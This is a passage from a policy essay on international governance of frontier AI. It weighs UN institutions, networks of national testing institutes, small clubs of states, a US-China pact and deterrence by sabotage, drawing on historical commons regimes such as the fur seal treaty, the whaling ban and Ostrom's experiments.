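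In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, talking was enough to restrain the players, but they could see the group's exact total after every round. American and Chinese negotiators have no such figure. Each government will choose what to disclose through the incident channel, and one whose secret project went wrong would have a strong reason to say nothing.

### Pressure from everyone else

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for three things:

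- Companies should have to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China was among them. By mid-October, more than 30 countries had signed, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

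Singapore went further at the UN on 26 September by proposing a framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set standards and safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting on 28 October, where Singapore's prime minister proposed a trial scheme for reporting incidents across borders (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). On 9 November, governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models and share warnings, according to Teige (2026) in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*.

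These governments speak for people who build little frontier AI but would suffer from an accident, a group that Ostrom's principles leave out. The governments' position is weak because they are asking others to hold back. Countries without whaling fleets were in a similar position when they outvoted the whalers in 1982 to ban commercial whaling, and the most determined whalers found ways around the ban.

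Some of the signatories have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines used to make the most advanced chips. London's sealskin market gave Britain comparable power over sealers outside the fur seal treaty. The Finnish and Norwegian call contains no threat to use such power, and a country that made one would risk retaliation from the United States or China.

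### One institution or many?

A single institution could give all sides the same facts, and shared facts helped the Los Angeles water users settle. But its members would be slow to agree on anything more. Chatham House warns that seeking consensus tends to reduce UN texts to what every member will accept, and that the UN generally cannot override sovereign governments on technology. The whaling treaty had a central commission, but for decades whaling inspectors answered to their own governments.

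Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan cited agreements on the law of the sea and climate change as examples. Neither is very encouraging. Overfishing has continued on the high seas, and carbon dioxide has kept accumulating since governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. The ozone treaty's strong rules also grew out of a framework convention, signed in 1985, but the negotiators had trade restrictions and cheap substitutes to help them.

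Komaitis wants national institutes for testing AI to grow into a network, as computer security teams did. After a malicious program disrupted much of the internet in 1988, teams sprang up in different countries and industries rather than under a world authority, and in 1990 they formed an organisation to exchange warnings. He wants the AI institutes to use methods that others can reproduce, so that governments no longer depend on AI companies for evidence about those companies.

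Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, thinks such a system is already emerging. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies pursue similar aims by different means. For example, Asia-Pacific governments in APEC rely on officials to approve the use of AI, while the South-East Asian group ASEAN wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them. Both approaches are meant to let people examine and challenge decisions. He calls this functional equivalence and argues that countries can cooperate without adopting identical rules.

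A network of institutes is more likely to detect danger than a single institute. If each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a hidden fault in a model, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of five working independently will notice it. The others also provide an alternative when one is captured or loses its funding, as the overlapping water agencies did in Los Angeles.

The internet is a weaker precedent for slowing a race. Nearly every network benefits from fixing a flaw, so its operators mainly need to hear about it, but a company or state that slows down gives up an advantage its rival may take. Turobov's documents also mostly concern topics such as data protection, jobs and health, and they show what international bodies have written down but not whether anyone obeys. A network of institutes could warn that a model was dangerous, but someone with power over the developer would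 still have to stop it.

States can combine the two designs. The Finnish and Norwegian call includes both shared testing and a possible central institution, and Komaitis objects only to relying on a central institution. Fisheries bodies already work with national scientists and set a joint limit. But neither design can restrain the United States or China unless they agree to take part.

### A small club

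A small club of states can act without 190 signatures, but it must include the main users of the resource. Four governments could protect the fur seals because they were the only sealing powers. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a group of Western leaders trying to build global controls. One of them, Mark Carney of Canada, has proposed a "technology stability" body. Without the United States and China, this group can set an example and draft an agreement, but its members have little AI development of their own to restrain.

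Uppsala University (2026) outlines a different club, in which mid-sized economies would pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own competitive models. This would make them less dependent on foreign systems and might earn them a seat in negotiations. The club would also add a competitor, and more competitors shortened the race in Gan's model.

A pact between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development, and each would have only one partner to watch. But it would be fragile, because either could end it by leaving, and neither would have allies inside the pact to help punish a breach. The fur seal treaty kept its members by paying them to stay. The United States could similarly offer China chips in exchange for inspections of the data centres that use them, and stop deliveries if China withdrew. But China would keep the chips already delivered,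 so the United States would have strengthened its rival if the pact failed.

### Restraint by threat

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that rivals would sabotage any country close to dominating the world through AI, starting with cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. Knowing this, states would avoid reckless bids for dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

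Maine's lobster fishers defended their territories in a comparable way, by destroying intruders' traps. When the conflict around Monhegan Island escalated, the islanders turned to the state government, but the United States and China would have no higher authority to appeal to.

Secret sabotage also shares a fault with the laboratory fines that players imposed without talking, in that the victim may not know what it is being punished for. It may even blame an accident or the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, which would help. The threats also depend on knowing what a rival is doing. If each of two countries has a 3 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other has done something that warrants an attack, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within ten years. Better inspections would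 therefore make even this design safer.

Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when failing to act is clearly worse than cooperating. The nuclear and chemical industries also began to police themselves after disasters, but they survived and could learn from them, which might not be possible after an AI catastrophe. A smaller accident could still give governments a reason to act, and they would respond faster if they had already agreed on whom to call and what inspectors may see.
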